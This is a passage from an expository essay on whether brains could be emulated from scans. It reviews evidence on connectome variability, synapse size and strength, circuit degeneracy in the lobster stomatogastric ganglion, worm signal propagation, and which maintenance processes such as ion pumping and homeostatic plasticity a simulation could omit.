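so a list of all 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits more.

The list could be shortened, since most neurons connect mainly to nearby cells. But even if each neuron's possible targets were limited to 10,000 neighbours, naming a target would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long. The answer changes only in small animals. The fly's row in the table counts each connected pair of neurons once, however many synapses join them.

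| Animal | Connections to list | Bits for the list | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 7,000 | 58,000 | 200 million |
| Fruit fly | 15 million | 260 million | about 360 million |
| Human | 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 billion |

A worm's genome is easily large enough to hold a full list of the connections between its neurons. A fly's genome could barely hold such a list, and it also has to encode the rest of the fly. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so the brain must grow by rules much shorter than the wiring they produce. Zador's simplest example is a grid, where the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire any number of cells.

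Compact rules can still produce elaborate behaviour. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents.

The genome's 750 megabytes don't fully describe an adult's brain, because the wiring also depends on accidents of growth and on everything the person has learned. Zador gives the example of place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups have a working map of this kind the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate, but the rat has to learn which cell goes with which spot. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper on the same idea, treats the genome as a lossy compression of the wiring, like a compressed photograph whose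 discarded detail can't be recovered from the file.

The genome also doesn't contain the rules in a form that a modeller can use. It acts through proteins in a growing embryo, so deriving a brain from it would mean simulating development in molecular detail, which is much finer than the cell-level detail the argument assumes would be enough. In practice, researchers look for the rules by comparing finished brains.

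### How much recurs from one animal to the next

Wiring is most regular in the worm *C. elegans*. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes its neurons as identifiable and consistent across individuals, with mostly the same connections. *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* draws on brain maps that Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published in 2021, covering eight genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. Witvliet's team found the same overall layout in all eight, but the connections, especially the weak ones, varied enough to make each brain partly unique.

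Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, made a much larger comparison in fruit flies. They compared three hemispheres, two from a map of one female's whole brain and one from a map of about half the brain of another. They estimated that 99 per cent of the neurons in the partial map closely matched the shape of a neuron in the other fly.

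Cell types were harder to match. Earlier researchers had proposed 5,235 types from the shapes of neurons in the partial map alone. Schlegel and colleagues clearly identified 56 per cent of these in the other fly, and another 13 per cent after merging or splitting some of them. They could not reliably find the remaining third, so they redefined a cell type as a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in another brain than to any other cell in their own brain.

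They then asked how often a connection between two types in one hemisphere turned up in another.

| Connection between two cell types | Chance of finding it again |
|---|---|
| Any connection, in the other fly | 53% |
| Any connection, on the other side of the same fly | 59–61% |
| Connection of one synapse, in one hemisphere of the other fly | 42% |
| Connection of more than ten synapses, in any other hemisphere | over 90% |

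Only 16 per cent of the connections have more than ten synapses, but they contain about 79 per cent of all the synapses. Most of the fly's synapses therefore belong to wiring common to the species, although most of its connections are weak and much less predictable. These figures may overstate the wiring's consistency a little, because they cover only the cell types that the researchers could match.

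The two sides of one fly's brain have the same genes and have lived through nearly the same events, yet about 40 per cent of the connections on one side are missing from the other. Some of this difference comes from chance in development and some from errors in the maps. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the known mapping errors and found that these could account for 65 per cent of the differences in connection strength between the two sides. The errors could also account for nearly all of the differences among weak connections, so nobody yet knows how many of those connections really vary.

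Even connections found in both flies can differ a good deal in strength. Those with 30 synapses in the partial map had 29 on average in the other fly, but a quarter had fewer than 13, and one in 20 had only one or two.

The flies also differed in the mushroom body, where they store memories of smells. One had about 2,590 Kenyon cells, the region's main neurons, on each side of its brain, and the other had 1,917 on the side that had been mapped. The connections that carry smell signals to these cells are largely random. A modeller could also assign them at random, but the result would represent a typical fly rather than a particular one.

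In 2025, another team released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Most of its cell types match the female's, and a small minority occur in only one sex or differ between the two. In mammals, nobody can match the neurons of two cortices one to one, so researchers have to rely on cell types and statistics.

### Growing a piece of cortex from statistics

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, tested how far statistics can go. In 2015 it published a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons. Nobody had mapped the wiring of such a piece of tissue, so the team generated it:

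1. They recorded from sample neurons, traced their branches and sorted them into 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and electrical behaviour together.
2. They filled the volume with copies of the traced cells, in the proportions measured in real tissue.
3. They found the places where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse.
4. They removed most of these possible contacts until the rest matched measured averages, such as the number of synapses that join a connected pair.

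The simulated tissue had about 8 million connections and 37 million synapses. It reproduced several findings that the team had not used to build it, including a switch between synchronised and irregular activity when the calcium concentration changes. This is good evidence that averages and cell shapes are enough to produce some of the cortex's general behaviour. It cannot be evidence about any individual brain, because the model combined data from many rats and its wiring had not been shaped by any rat's experience.

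The MICrONS project later provided a way to check what such rules miss. Its researchers showed videos to a mouse while recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then cut the same tissue into thin sections and mapped it with an electron microscope. The results, published in 2025, cover about a cubic millimetre, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly 500 million synapses.

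Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used this map to compare connected neurons with pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting. Neurons that responded to similar features in the videos were more likely to be connected, even when they had the same opportunity for contact. A procedure that uses only shape and position cannot produce this pattern. Others working on the same tissue found that many inhibitory neurons connect selectively to particular types of cell within reach.

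A modeller could add the inhibitory neurons' preferences to the rules, since those preferences depend on cell type. The preference for similar responses is harder to include, because the modeller would have to specify what each cell responds to before the program wired it up, and that depends partly on what the animal has seen. Even then, the rule would give only the odds that two cells connect, so two pieces of cortex grown by the same rules could have the same statistics but share almost no individual connections.

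### From the size of a synapse to its strength

An electron microscope shows how large each synapse is, but not how strongly it acts. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes early recordings from connected pairs of pyramidal cells in rat cortex, in which the response varied 20-fold from pair to pair and was only weakly related to the number of synapses or their position on the dendrite. Simulations suggested that most of the variation came from differences in the chance that a synapse releases its transmitter. The stain that marked the cells also hid the fine structure of the synapses, so the researchers could not check whether size mattered.

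In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler-Rickauer, Köstinger and colleagues directly tested whether a synapse's size predicts its strength. They recorded from connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then used light and electron microscopy to examine every likely contact between the same cells. Synaptic strength increased linearly with size. If that relation holds elsewhere, a modeller can estimate a synapse's strength by measuring its area in a scan and multiplying by a constant. The evidence covers only a few connections of one kind, because recording from living cells and then reconstructing the same cells is slow.

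The constant may also differ between regions. *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite* reports a correlation of 0.86 between the volume of a dendritic spine's head and the area of its synaptic contact in the cortex, but only 0.42 in the cerebellum. A modeller would also have to measure the thin neck that joins a spine to its dendrite, because the neck weakens the signal.

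Average strength is not all that a model needs. Transmitter leaves a synapse in packets, and Holler-Rickauer and colleagues found that their synapses had at least 2.7 release sites on average. If a synapse has n sites, each releases a packet with probability p, and each packet produces a response of size q, then

average response = n × p × q

chance of no response = (1 − p)ⁿ

Two synapses with three release sites each could differ in p, the probability that a site releases a packet, and q, the response to one packet. If one has p = 0.5 and q = 1, and the other has p = 0.25 and q = 2, both produce an average response of 1.5, so a scan that gave only average strength would not distinguish them. But the first fails 12.5 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent. They would probably also respond differently to a rapid series of spikes, because a synapse that releases more readily tends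 to run short of packets sooner.

Modellers can't avoid the problem by giving every connection between two cell types the same typical strength. *Synaptic connectivity to L2/3 of primary visual cortex measured by two-photon optogenetic stimulation* found that responses varied widely even within one class of connection, and that a few connections were much stronger and more reliable than the rest. Using the average would weaken these few connections, which may influence the network most.

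The size of a synapse also doesn't show what its signal is about. In a 2021 study, Scholl and colleagues looked at neurons in the visual cortex that respond best to edges at a particular angle. They expected the strongest synapses on a cell to carry signals tuned to the cell's own preferred angle, but found no relation between a synapse's size and how closely its tuning matched the cell's. If a cell gets its preference from the combined effect of many inputs, a map that omits the small synapses could fail to capture that preference.

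### What a cell's type reveals

A cell's electrical behaviour is harder to see than a synapse, because standard electron microscopy does not show which ion channels are in the membrane. The usual solution is to identify the cell's type from its shape and fill in the missing electrical properties from measurements of living cells of that type.

A neuron's electrical behaviour can be inferred from its shape to a considerable extent. In 2020, Nathan Gouwens and colleagues at the Allen Institute recorded from more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex, measured which genes were active in each cell, and traced the branches of some of them. They defined 28 types in which shape, gene activity and electrical behaviour largely agreed. Federico Scala and colleagues made similar measurements in the motor cortex in 2021. They found clear differences between broad families of neurons,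 but often no sharp boundaries between the types within a family.

So a modeller can make a good first guess at a cell's firing pattern from its type. These guesses may still be too crude once the cells are connected, for reasons that can be seen in a much smaller nervous system.

### Many settings for one rhythm

The lobster circuit in which Szücs and colleagues tested their electronic neuron belongs to the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of cells that crabs also have. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order. Biologists know the circuit's wiring and can find the same neurons in every individual. If wiring and cell type were enough to determine a circuit's other properties, they ought to be enough here.

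Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three model neurons and seven synapses. They set each synapse to one of five or six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), which covers everything from no effect to near-total control of the receiving cell. They also used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Each version behaved like real neurons of its type when cut off from the others. Running every combination meant simulating

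5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and accepted a circuit only if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the original set.

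The successful circuits had little else in common. Every combination of the model neurons appeared among them, and all but one of the synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception, a synapse between the two follower neurons, was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits. Prinz and colleagues found that most synapses still ranged from one extreme to the other even among circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10 per cent on all 15 features. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a 2026 modelling paper, used a different method and found similar variation, with 7 of its 15 parameters spanning more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

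Real animals vary too, though less than the models. Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many important properties of the real circuit differ two- to sixfold between individuals.

The variety of successful circuits shows only that nobody can work backwards from a rhythm to the synaptic strengths that produced it. Someone who had measured the strengths could still predict the rhythm, although these results are often cited against reading function from structure. Stronger evidence against it comes from other simulations in the same paper, in which Prinz and colleagues kept every synaptic strength the same but swapped in other versions of the neurons. The rhythms changed completely. In one case, two of the three neurons fell silent, and in another the bursts came in the wrong order. A perfect map of the synapses, with the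 correct strengths and cell types, would not have distinguished these circuits.

The paper used simple, single-compartment neurons and left out two cell types. But *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 study of 100 such circuits, points the same way. It found that the circuits tolerated changes in synaptic conductances better than changes in the conductances of the cells' own ion channels. This is a problem for anyone working from electron microscope images, which show synapses well but ion channels hardly at all.

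Averaging across animals is also risky. Suppose a circuit works only when two of its strengths multiply to about 10. One animal has strengths of 1 and 10, and another has 10 and 1. Both strengths average 5.5, which gives a product of about 30, so the averaged circuit fails even though both animals were healthy. A species-generic emulation built from average values could have this fault, so it would be safer to take all the values for a circuit from one animal.

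Since so many combinations work, a model may tolerate errors in many of its values. But *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which fitted 31 parameters of the crab's circuit, notes that neural systems can be robust to some changes in parameters and highly sensitive to others. Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may also behave differently in others. Marder describes experiments in which crabs kept their rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity, until extreme conditions made it break down in ways that differed between animals. Testing whether a model copies one particular crab would therefore require such extreme conditions.

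### When signals depart from the wiring

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm since 1986, so they can compare it with the signals that pass between cells. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for most of the neurons in the head. The researchers bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds with a brief, narrowly focused pulse of light, and watched all the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head.

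In 1,310 pairs, about 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The statistical test was strict, so the true number is probably higher. Pairs with a direct connection in the map were more likely to show a detectable effect. But many directly connected pairs showed none, and some neurons responded strongly to cells they were barely linked to in the map.

A signal can also travel through intermediate cells, so a fair prediction has to be based on the whole network. Randi and colleagues ran a simulation using connection strengths from the map, estimates from gene activity of which synapses excite and which inhibit, and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But over all pairs R² was below zero, meaning the simulation's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response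 for every pair.

They then tried to find out what was wrong.

- They let the computer choose the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements, without adding any new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.
- They repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides and some other chemical signals that spread outside synapses. These worms matched the map better than normal worms did, though again not well. The comparison also yielded 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by such signals.

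Signals outside the synapses therefore explain only part of the mismatch, since the responses of mutants without them still differed from the map's predictions. The rest could come from the simulation's assumptions, which Randi and colleagues acknowledge might be wrong, or from changes in the worm's state between trials. The worms were also unusual, because the added genes made them much slower than normal and the experimenters had immobilised them. The wiring maps came from other worms, and Witvliet's work showed that connections can differ even between genetically identical worms.

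Someone who had both the wiring map and the list of transmitters could still mistake an excitatory connection for an inhibitory one. For example, a temperature-sensing neuron called AFD can inhibit its partner, AIY, with the transmitter glutamate. In the living worm, however, AFD excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide whose effect outweighs that of the glutamate.

Randi and colleagues tried to predict which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm. The measured signals gave better predictions than either the raw synapse counts or the simulation based on the map, though some of this advantage came from picking the best six neurons to drive the prediction. Still, if researchers cannot predict how signals travel among 300 neurons after nearly four decades of access to the wiring, a map of a larger brain is unlikely to be enough by itself. More recent modellers have used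 the measured signals as a target. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, compares these signals with the responses of a simulation of the neurons that control crawling.

### Adding labels and recordings

Researchers who want to emulate brains now rarely propose to work from wiring alone. In response to these results, they also want to record from the same brain while the animal is alive, and later label its molecules to show which are where.

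Labels address the most obvious gap. Zanichelli and colleagues point to expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak tissue in a gel and swell it until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Coloured tags can then mark receptors, transmitters and ion channels, which electron microscopy mostly misses. Tags for neuropeptides and their receptors might have revealed the second signal from AFD to AIY, but not necessarily which of the two signals was stronger. In the lobster simulations, versions of one cell type with different amounts of the same channels produced different rhythms, which suggests that a modeller needs to know how many channels of each kind a cell has. Counting proteins accurately across a whole brain is much harder than detecting them.

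Recordings of activity can supply information the labels lack, but they are often not enough. If two neurons always fire together because a third drives both, and a fourth fires just afterwards, recording alone can't show which of the two excites it, but stimulating them one at a time can. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, and they call for experiments like the one on the worm in other small animals. They want wiring, molecules and activity measured in the same individuals, so that researchers can find out which measurements matter.

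Such data are very rare. The MICrONS project mapped wiring and recorded activity in the same mouse, but the map has few molecular labels and the recordings cover only a small part of the brain. No one has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that, for the foreseeable future, progress in mapping large brains will continue to outpace progress in recording from them.

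For a human brain, then, the reply depends on what researchers can learn elsewhere. They would measure structure, molecules and behaviour together in animals and in living human tissue removed during surgery, work out how to predict behaviour from structure and molecules, and apply the method to a brain that they could only scan. Nothing in the evidence rules this out, and the linear relation between synapse size and strength is an early example of such a prediction. A convincing test would be to predict how a new animal's cells respond to stimulation, using only its scan, and compare the predictions with recordings that the modellers had not seen. No one has passed such a test for a whole brain, even a worm's.

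The translation might not need to be perfect. Prinz and colleagues suggest that living neurons reach a working combination of channels by tuning themselves, adjusting one channel to compensate for another. A model that included this tuning could correct some of the errors in its starting values. But it might settle on a different working combination from the one the individual had, and under premise 4, the simulation would leave out maintenance processes like this tuning.

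## Which metabolic and maintenance processes could be left out

Premise 4 of the argument is that a model can omit the processes that only keep cells alive, or replace them with constants. Software that emulates old computers already does something similar. The main memory of most computers leaks charge, so the machine has to rewrite every bit many times a second. An emulator stores each bit without simulating the leak or the rewriting, because the two cancel.

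Much of a cell's upkeep only replaces what breaks down. A living neuron, for example, keeps making new proteins as old ones degrade. Nothing in a program degrades this way, so a simulation can leave out both the breakdown and the replacement. This causes an error only when production and breakdown don't balance, such as when a busy cell builds more ion channels than it loses.

### A test for omission

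Neuroscientists have no standard test for what a model can leave out, but the criterion for scale separation suggests one. A process is safe to omit if the cell's voltage, synaptic strengths and other summary variables would follow the same course without it. Whether they would depends on how much brain time the simulation covers:

- If a process holds a variable steady for the whole run, the model can use a constant.
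- If a process changes the cell much more slowly than the run lasts, the model can freeze its effects at their starting values.
- If a process affects signals only through one or two quantities, the model can track those quantities and ignore the chemistry behind them.
- If a process responds to activity in a way that alters later signals, or holds information particular to the individual, the model has to keep its effect.

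A process that responds to activity may still be cheap to include, if one or two variables capture the response.

Which processes a simulation could leave out depends largely on the length of the simulated period. Suppose a protein has a half-life of ten days and the cell stops replacing it. After an hour the cell has lost 0.3 per cent of its supply, which a model could ignore, but after a year it has lost practically all of it.

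The table applies the test to a healthy adult brain.

| Process | Treatment in a run of a few minutes | Where the treatment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Hold the level of ATP constant | Long food shortage, low oxygen, very intense firing |
| Ion pumping | Hold the ion gradients constant | Thin axons, sustained firing |
| Protein replacement | Leave out breakdown and replacement | Runs of hours or more, in which cells change their numbers of channels and receptors |
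| Transport inside cells | Freeze the supplies at each synapse | Lasting learning, which needs new proteins at particular synapses |
| DNA repair | Leave out damage and repair | Runs of years, in which cells age |
| Waste clearance | Leave out waste and clearance | Runs of a day or more, in which some by-products act as signals |
| Blood flow | Assume a steady supply | Strokes, fainting, comparison with brain scans that measure blood flow |
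| Temperature | Use one constant | Fever, animals whose body temperature varies |
| Immune defence | Leave it out | Infection, growth stages in which immune cells remove synapses |

Adenosine is a by-product of cells' use of ATP that also acts as a signal. It builds up in parts of the brain during waking hours and binds to receptors that promote sleep. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking those receptors. A simulation of a brain over a whole day would therefore need a variable for adenosine, but not for every reaction that produces it.

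Temperature is simpler to handle, because a modeller can allow for it by changing one number. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the rates in their equations triple with every rise of 10 °C. On that assumption, a fever that raises the brain's temperature by 2 °C would speed up the channels by a factor of 3^0.2, or about 1.25, which is too much to ignore.

The best way to test whether a process can be left out is to build one model with it and one without it, and compare how they behave. Researchers have done this for ion pumping, which uses most of the brain's energy.

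### How long a neuron could run without its pumps

The sodium-potassium pump moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in for each molecule of ATP it uses. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) report in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* that neurons spend most of their energy on reversing the ion flows that electrical signals cause. In grey matter, currents at excitatory synapses account for about 57 per cent of the energy used for electrical signalling, and spikes for another 23 per cent.

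Hodgkin–Huxley models leave the pump out by fixing the ion gradients. The voltage at which the net flow of sodium stops, E_Na, depends on the concentrations outside and inside the cell:

E_Na = (RT/F) ln([Na]outside / [Na]inside)

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and F the charge on a mole of sodium ions. RT/F is about 26 millivolts, so doubling the sodium inside the cell lowers E_Na by 26 × ln 2, or about 18 millivolts. The model keeps E_Na constant however often the cell fires.

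A short calculation shows how quickly the gradient would run down if the pumps stopped:

1. A typical membrane stores 1 microfarad per square centimetre. Raising its voltage by 100 millivolts takes 10⁻⁷ coulombs per square centimetre.
2. Dividing by F (96,500 coulombs per mole) gives about 10⁻¹² moles of sodium per square centimetre for each spike.
3. Multiplying by the ratio of surface to volume gives the rise in concentration. The ratio is 3/r for a round cell body of radius r and 2/r for a long axon.

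Neurons contain about 12 millimoles of sodium per litre (mM) at rest.

| | Cell body, radius 10 micrometres | Axon, radius 0.1 micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in sodium per spike | 0.0031 mM | 0.21 mM |
| Spikes until sodium doubles | about 3,900 | about 60 |
| Time at 10 spikes per second | about 6.5 minutes | about 6 seconds |

These are the smallest possible amounts of sodium. Real spikes let in more because some sodium enters while potassium is already leaving, and the two charges cancel. The squid axon lets in about four times the minimum, though some mammalian axons stay much closer to the minimum. Sodium also enters at synapses.

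A model with fixed gradients in effect assumes perfect pumps, which remove every sodium ion as soon as it enters. Its error comes from the lag in real pumps and the small current they produce while they catch up, so the calculation doesn't mean that the model goes wrong after 60 spikes.

### A pump that ends a tadpole's swim

The sodium-potassium pump moves three positive charges out of the cell for every two it brings in, which lowers the cell's voltage slightly. By a rough estimate, a cell body with a radius of 10 micrometres that fires 20 times a second takes in an average sodium current of about 25 picoamperes. Pumping this sodium back out produces a net outward current a third as large, about 8 picoamperes. In a cell with a resistance of 500 megaohms, that lowers the voltage by about 4 millivolts.

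In *Short-Term Memory of Motor Network Performance via Activity-Dependent Potentiation of Na+/K+ Pump*, Zhang and Sillar (2012) measured an effect of this size in the spinal cords of young frog tadpoles. After a bout of swimming, the voltage of 87 of 202 neurons dropped below its resting level, by 4.4 millivolts on average and by as much as 10 in some cells. The voltage took about 49 seconds to recover. The drop grew with the number of spikes the cell had fired.

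Several tests suggested that the pump caused the drop. A toxin that blocks sodium spikes abolished it, as did ouabain, a drug that blocks the pump. The cell's electrical resistance didn't change during the drop, which suggests that no ion channels had opened or closed. The drop also affected behaviour. Tadpoles normally swim for a shorter time if they have just finished another swim, but shortly after a dose of ouabain they swam for much longer, sometimes for several minutes. With longer exposure they almost stopped swimming, presumably because their ion gradients had run down. So the pump both limited how long the tadpoles swam and maintained the ion gradients their neurons needed to fire.

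In *Mechanisms underlying the activity-dependent regulation of locomotor network performance*, Zhang, Picton and colleagues (2015) gave tadpoles a drug that increases pump activity, and its effects were similar to those of a short rest between swims. This result strengthens the evidence from ouabain, which is weaker alone because a drug that blocks pumps disturbs a cell in many ways.

*Computer simulations of a dynamic sodium pump-mediated hyperpolarization and short-term motor memory* (Heitler, Hachoumi and colleagues, 2025) compares models of a swimming circuit with and without the sodium pump. It reduces the circuit to two excitatory and two inhibitory neurons. Earlier published models of the circuit left out pumps that respond to neural activity.

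| Version of the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| No pumps | Swimming continued indefinitely at 32 cycles a second |
| Pumps in the inhibitory neurons | Swimming stopped after about 30 seconds, and a second swim soon afterwards was shorter |
| Pumps in all four neurons, plus an extra ion channel in the excitatory ones | Swimming stopped after about 46 seconds |
| All four pumps, with an added current that cancelled the pump's current in the inhibitory neurons | Swimming had not stopped after 200 seconds |
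| All four pumps, with E_Na fixed in the inhibitory neurons | Swimming had not stopped after 200 seconds |

The last version matters most for premise 4 because a standard Hodgkin–Huxley model also fixes E_Na. In the normal run, E_Na fell only from 50.0 to 44.4 millivolts, which corresponds to internal sodium rising from 16 to about 20 mM. This rise was far smaller than a doubling, but it was enough to determine whether the animal stopped.

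Heitler and his colleagues chose the number of pumps by hand to produce a realistic drop in voltage, and they used four model neurons to represent thousands. The simulation therefore shows that the explanation is plausible, but does not prove that real swims end this way. To model the pumps, the program had to track only one extra quantity, the sodium concentration in each cell, and it made the pump rate proportional to the excess over 16 mM. It did not represent the pump's structure or the supply of ATP.

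Mice show this effect too. *Sodium Pumps Mediate Activity-Dependent Changes in Mammalian Motor Networks* reports a long-lasting drop of about 5 millivolts in 52 of 126 motor neurons from the mouse spinal cord. In *Bimodal modulation of short-term motor memory via dynamic sodium pumps*, Hachoumi, Rensner and colleagues (2022) distinguish pumps that work all the time and help to set the resting voltage from pumps that start only after intense firing. A modeller may be able to replace the extra variable with constants in neurons that lack the second kind of pump or rarely fire fast.

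### How food shortage changes what a neuron signals

Energy supply seems the safest thing to hold constant, since a healthy brain protects its supply well. Padamsey and his colleagues tested what happens when food is scarce for weeks. They fed male mice so little that they lost 15 per cent of their weight, then let them eat until full before each recording so that momentary hunger would not affect the results. They recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films and moving stripes.

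The underfed mice saved energy at their synapses. Excitatory currents were 29 per cent smaller than in well-fed mice, so the calculated amount of ATP needed to reverse them was also 29 per cent lower. The neurons still fired as often because their electrical resistance rose by 22 per cent and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

This saving made the neurons less precise. Cells closer to their threshold are more likely to fire from random fluctuations, so the neurons responded to a range of stripe angles 32 per cent wider than normal. In a water maze, the underfed mice were worse than the others at telling apart two striped patterns that differed by 7.5 degrees, but not significantly worse when the difference was 10 degrees or 5. Ten days of treatment with leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the neurons' precision even though the mice's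 food was still restricted.

A cell-level model can reproduce much of this without simulating metabolism. The researchers took a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with a source of random variation, weakened its synapses, raised its resistance and moved its resting voltage. Its responses to repeated stimuli became 62 per cent more variable, and it responded to a wider range of angles. To simulate a long fast, a modeller could make these three values depend on a fourth, the level of leptin.

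The rule would probably have to differ between the sexes. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated part of the study in females that had lost the same share of their weight.

| Change in underfed mice | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
| Rate of ATP use in the visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
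| Selectivity for stripe angle | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

The females' results all point in the same direction as the males', so a smaller effect may exist that the experiment could not detect.

These results also raise a problem for models that use fixed constants. Laboratories often restrict animals' food to motivate them in experiments. If the constants come from underfed males, the model will have the visual precision of an underfed male, and that precision won't change when the simulated animal eats.

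### Ion channels that adjust to activity

A neuron replaces its ion channels throughout its life, yet it usually keeps firing in its own characteristic way. O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, built a model of how it might do so. Calcium enters a neuron when it is active, so the average calcium level can serve as a measure of activity. For each type of channel i, they write

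τᵢ dmᵢ/dt = Ca_target − Ca

τ_g dgᵢ/dt = mᵢ − gᵢ

where mᵢ is the amount of messenger RNA from which the cell makes the channel, gᵢ is the conductance of all channels of that type, and the τs set the speeds. If the cell is too quiet, calcium is below its target and mᵢ rises, so the cell makes more channels. The adjustment stops only when average calcium reaches the target.

If every conductance starts out small, the final ratio between two of them depends only on their speeds:

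g₁/g₂ ≈ τ₂/τ₁

A channel type with half the τ of another ends up with about twice the conductance. The ratios between conductances give each kind of cell its characteristic behaviour. O'Leary and colleagues ran one model neuron 20 times from different random starting values. It always settled into a similar bursting pattern, although the final conductances varied several-fold between runs.

In a simulation of a few minutes, a modeller can hold neurons' conductances fixed, because cells adjust them slowly compared with electrical activity. In a simulation of weeks, particularly if the brain's inputs change, neurons without this adjustment might fall silent or fire too much where living ones would have adapted.

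Including the process badly could be worse than leaving it out. If a modeller measures a cell's conductances correctly but sets its calcium target slightly too high, the rule will keep changing the conductances until the cell reaches the wrong level of activity. When O'Leary and colleagues gave two channel types separate calcium targets that did not match exactly, both conductances grew without limit.

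Even a correct rule doesn't always restore normal function. In the model, a cell that lost one type of channel sometimes compensated completely, but in other cases the adjustment itself made it malfunction. This happens because the cell senses its average calcium, and many abnormal firing patterns have a normal average. Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, found that the same kind of feedback could keep a neuron working as its membrane grew, but that deleting channels could disrupt this compensation.

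Living neurons may also use more than one mechanism to keep their firing rates stable. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis*, a study of fruit flies, proposes that neurons respond to the loss of a particular ion channel as well as to changes in their overall activity. If so, the rule with a single calcium target is too simple. Experimenters would have to measure how each cell type responds to several disturbances before a modeller could rely on the rule in long simulations.

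### Memories that outlast their proteins

The proteins that strengthen a synapse last for hours or days, but memories can last for decades. If a protein has a half-life of one day, only about one in a billion of the original molecules is left after a month. Francis Crick proposed in 1984 that synaptic proteins might preserve a memory by continually interacting, with new copies replacing those that broke down.

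*KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two proteins whose bond seems to maintain memories. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses and, unlike most related enzymes, is always active. KIBRA holds it in place at the synapses that learning has strengthened. Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025) describes a molecular swap in which new proteins replace old ones while the bond between PKMζ and KIBRA persists.

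The researchers tested the idea with a drug that stops the two proteins from binding. In slices of mouse hippocampus, they strengthened one set of synapses with intense stimulation, waited three hours and added the drug. The strengthened synapses weakened again, while a second set that had not received the stimulation stayed the same. The lost strength did not return after they washed the drug out, which suggests that the bond preserves the change rather than just helping to express it.

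They also trained mice to avoid the part of an arena where they received shocks, and injected the drug into the hippocampus a day later. Two days after the injection, untreated mice still avoided it but treated ones did not. The drug had no such effect in mice bred without PKMζ, so it probably doesn't damage memory by some other route. Another experiment showed that the two proteins were still maintaining a memory a month after it formed.

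Mice without PKMζ can still learn, because related enzymes take over. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues removed a second enzyme as well and concluded in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* that this family of enzymes is crucial for lasting memory. According to *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family*, a 2026 review, mice have poorer spatial memory if their excitatory neurons either lack KIBRA or contain about 2.5 times the normal amount.

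If a synapse keeps its strength while all its molecules are replaced, a simulation can store that strength as a number instead of tracking the molecules. A run of many years might need one more number, for how often replacement fails and the synapse weakens.

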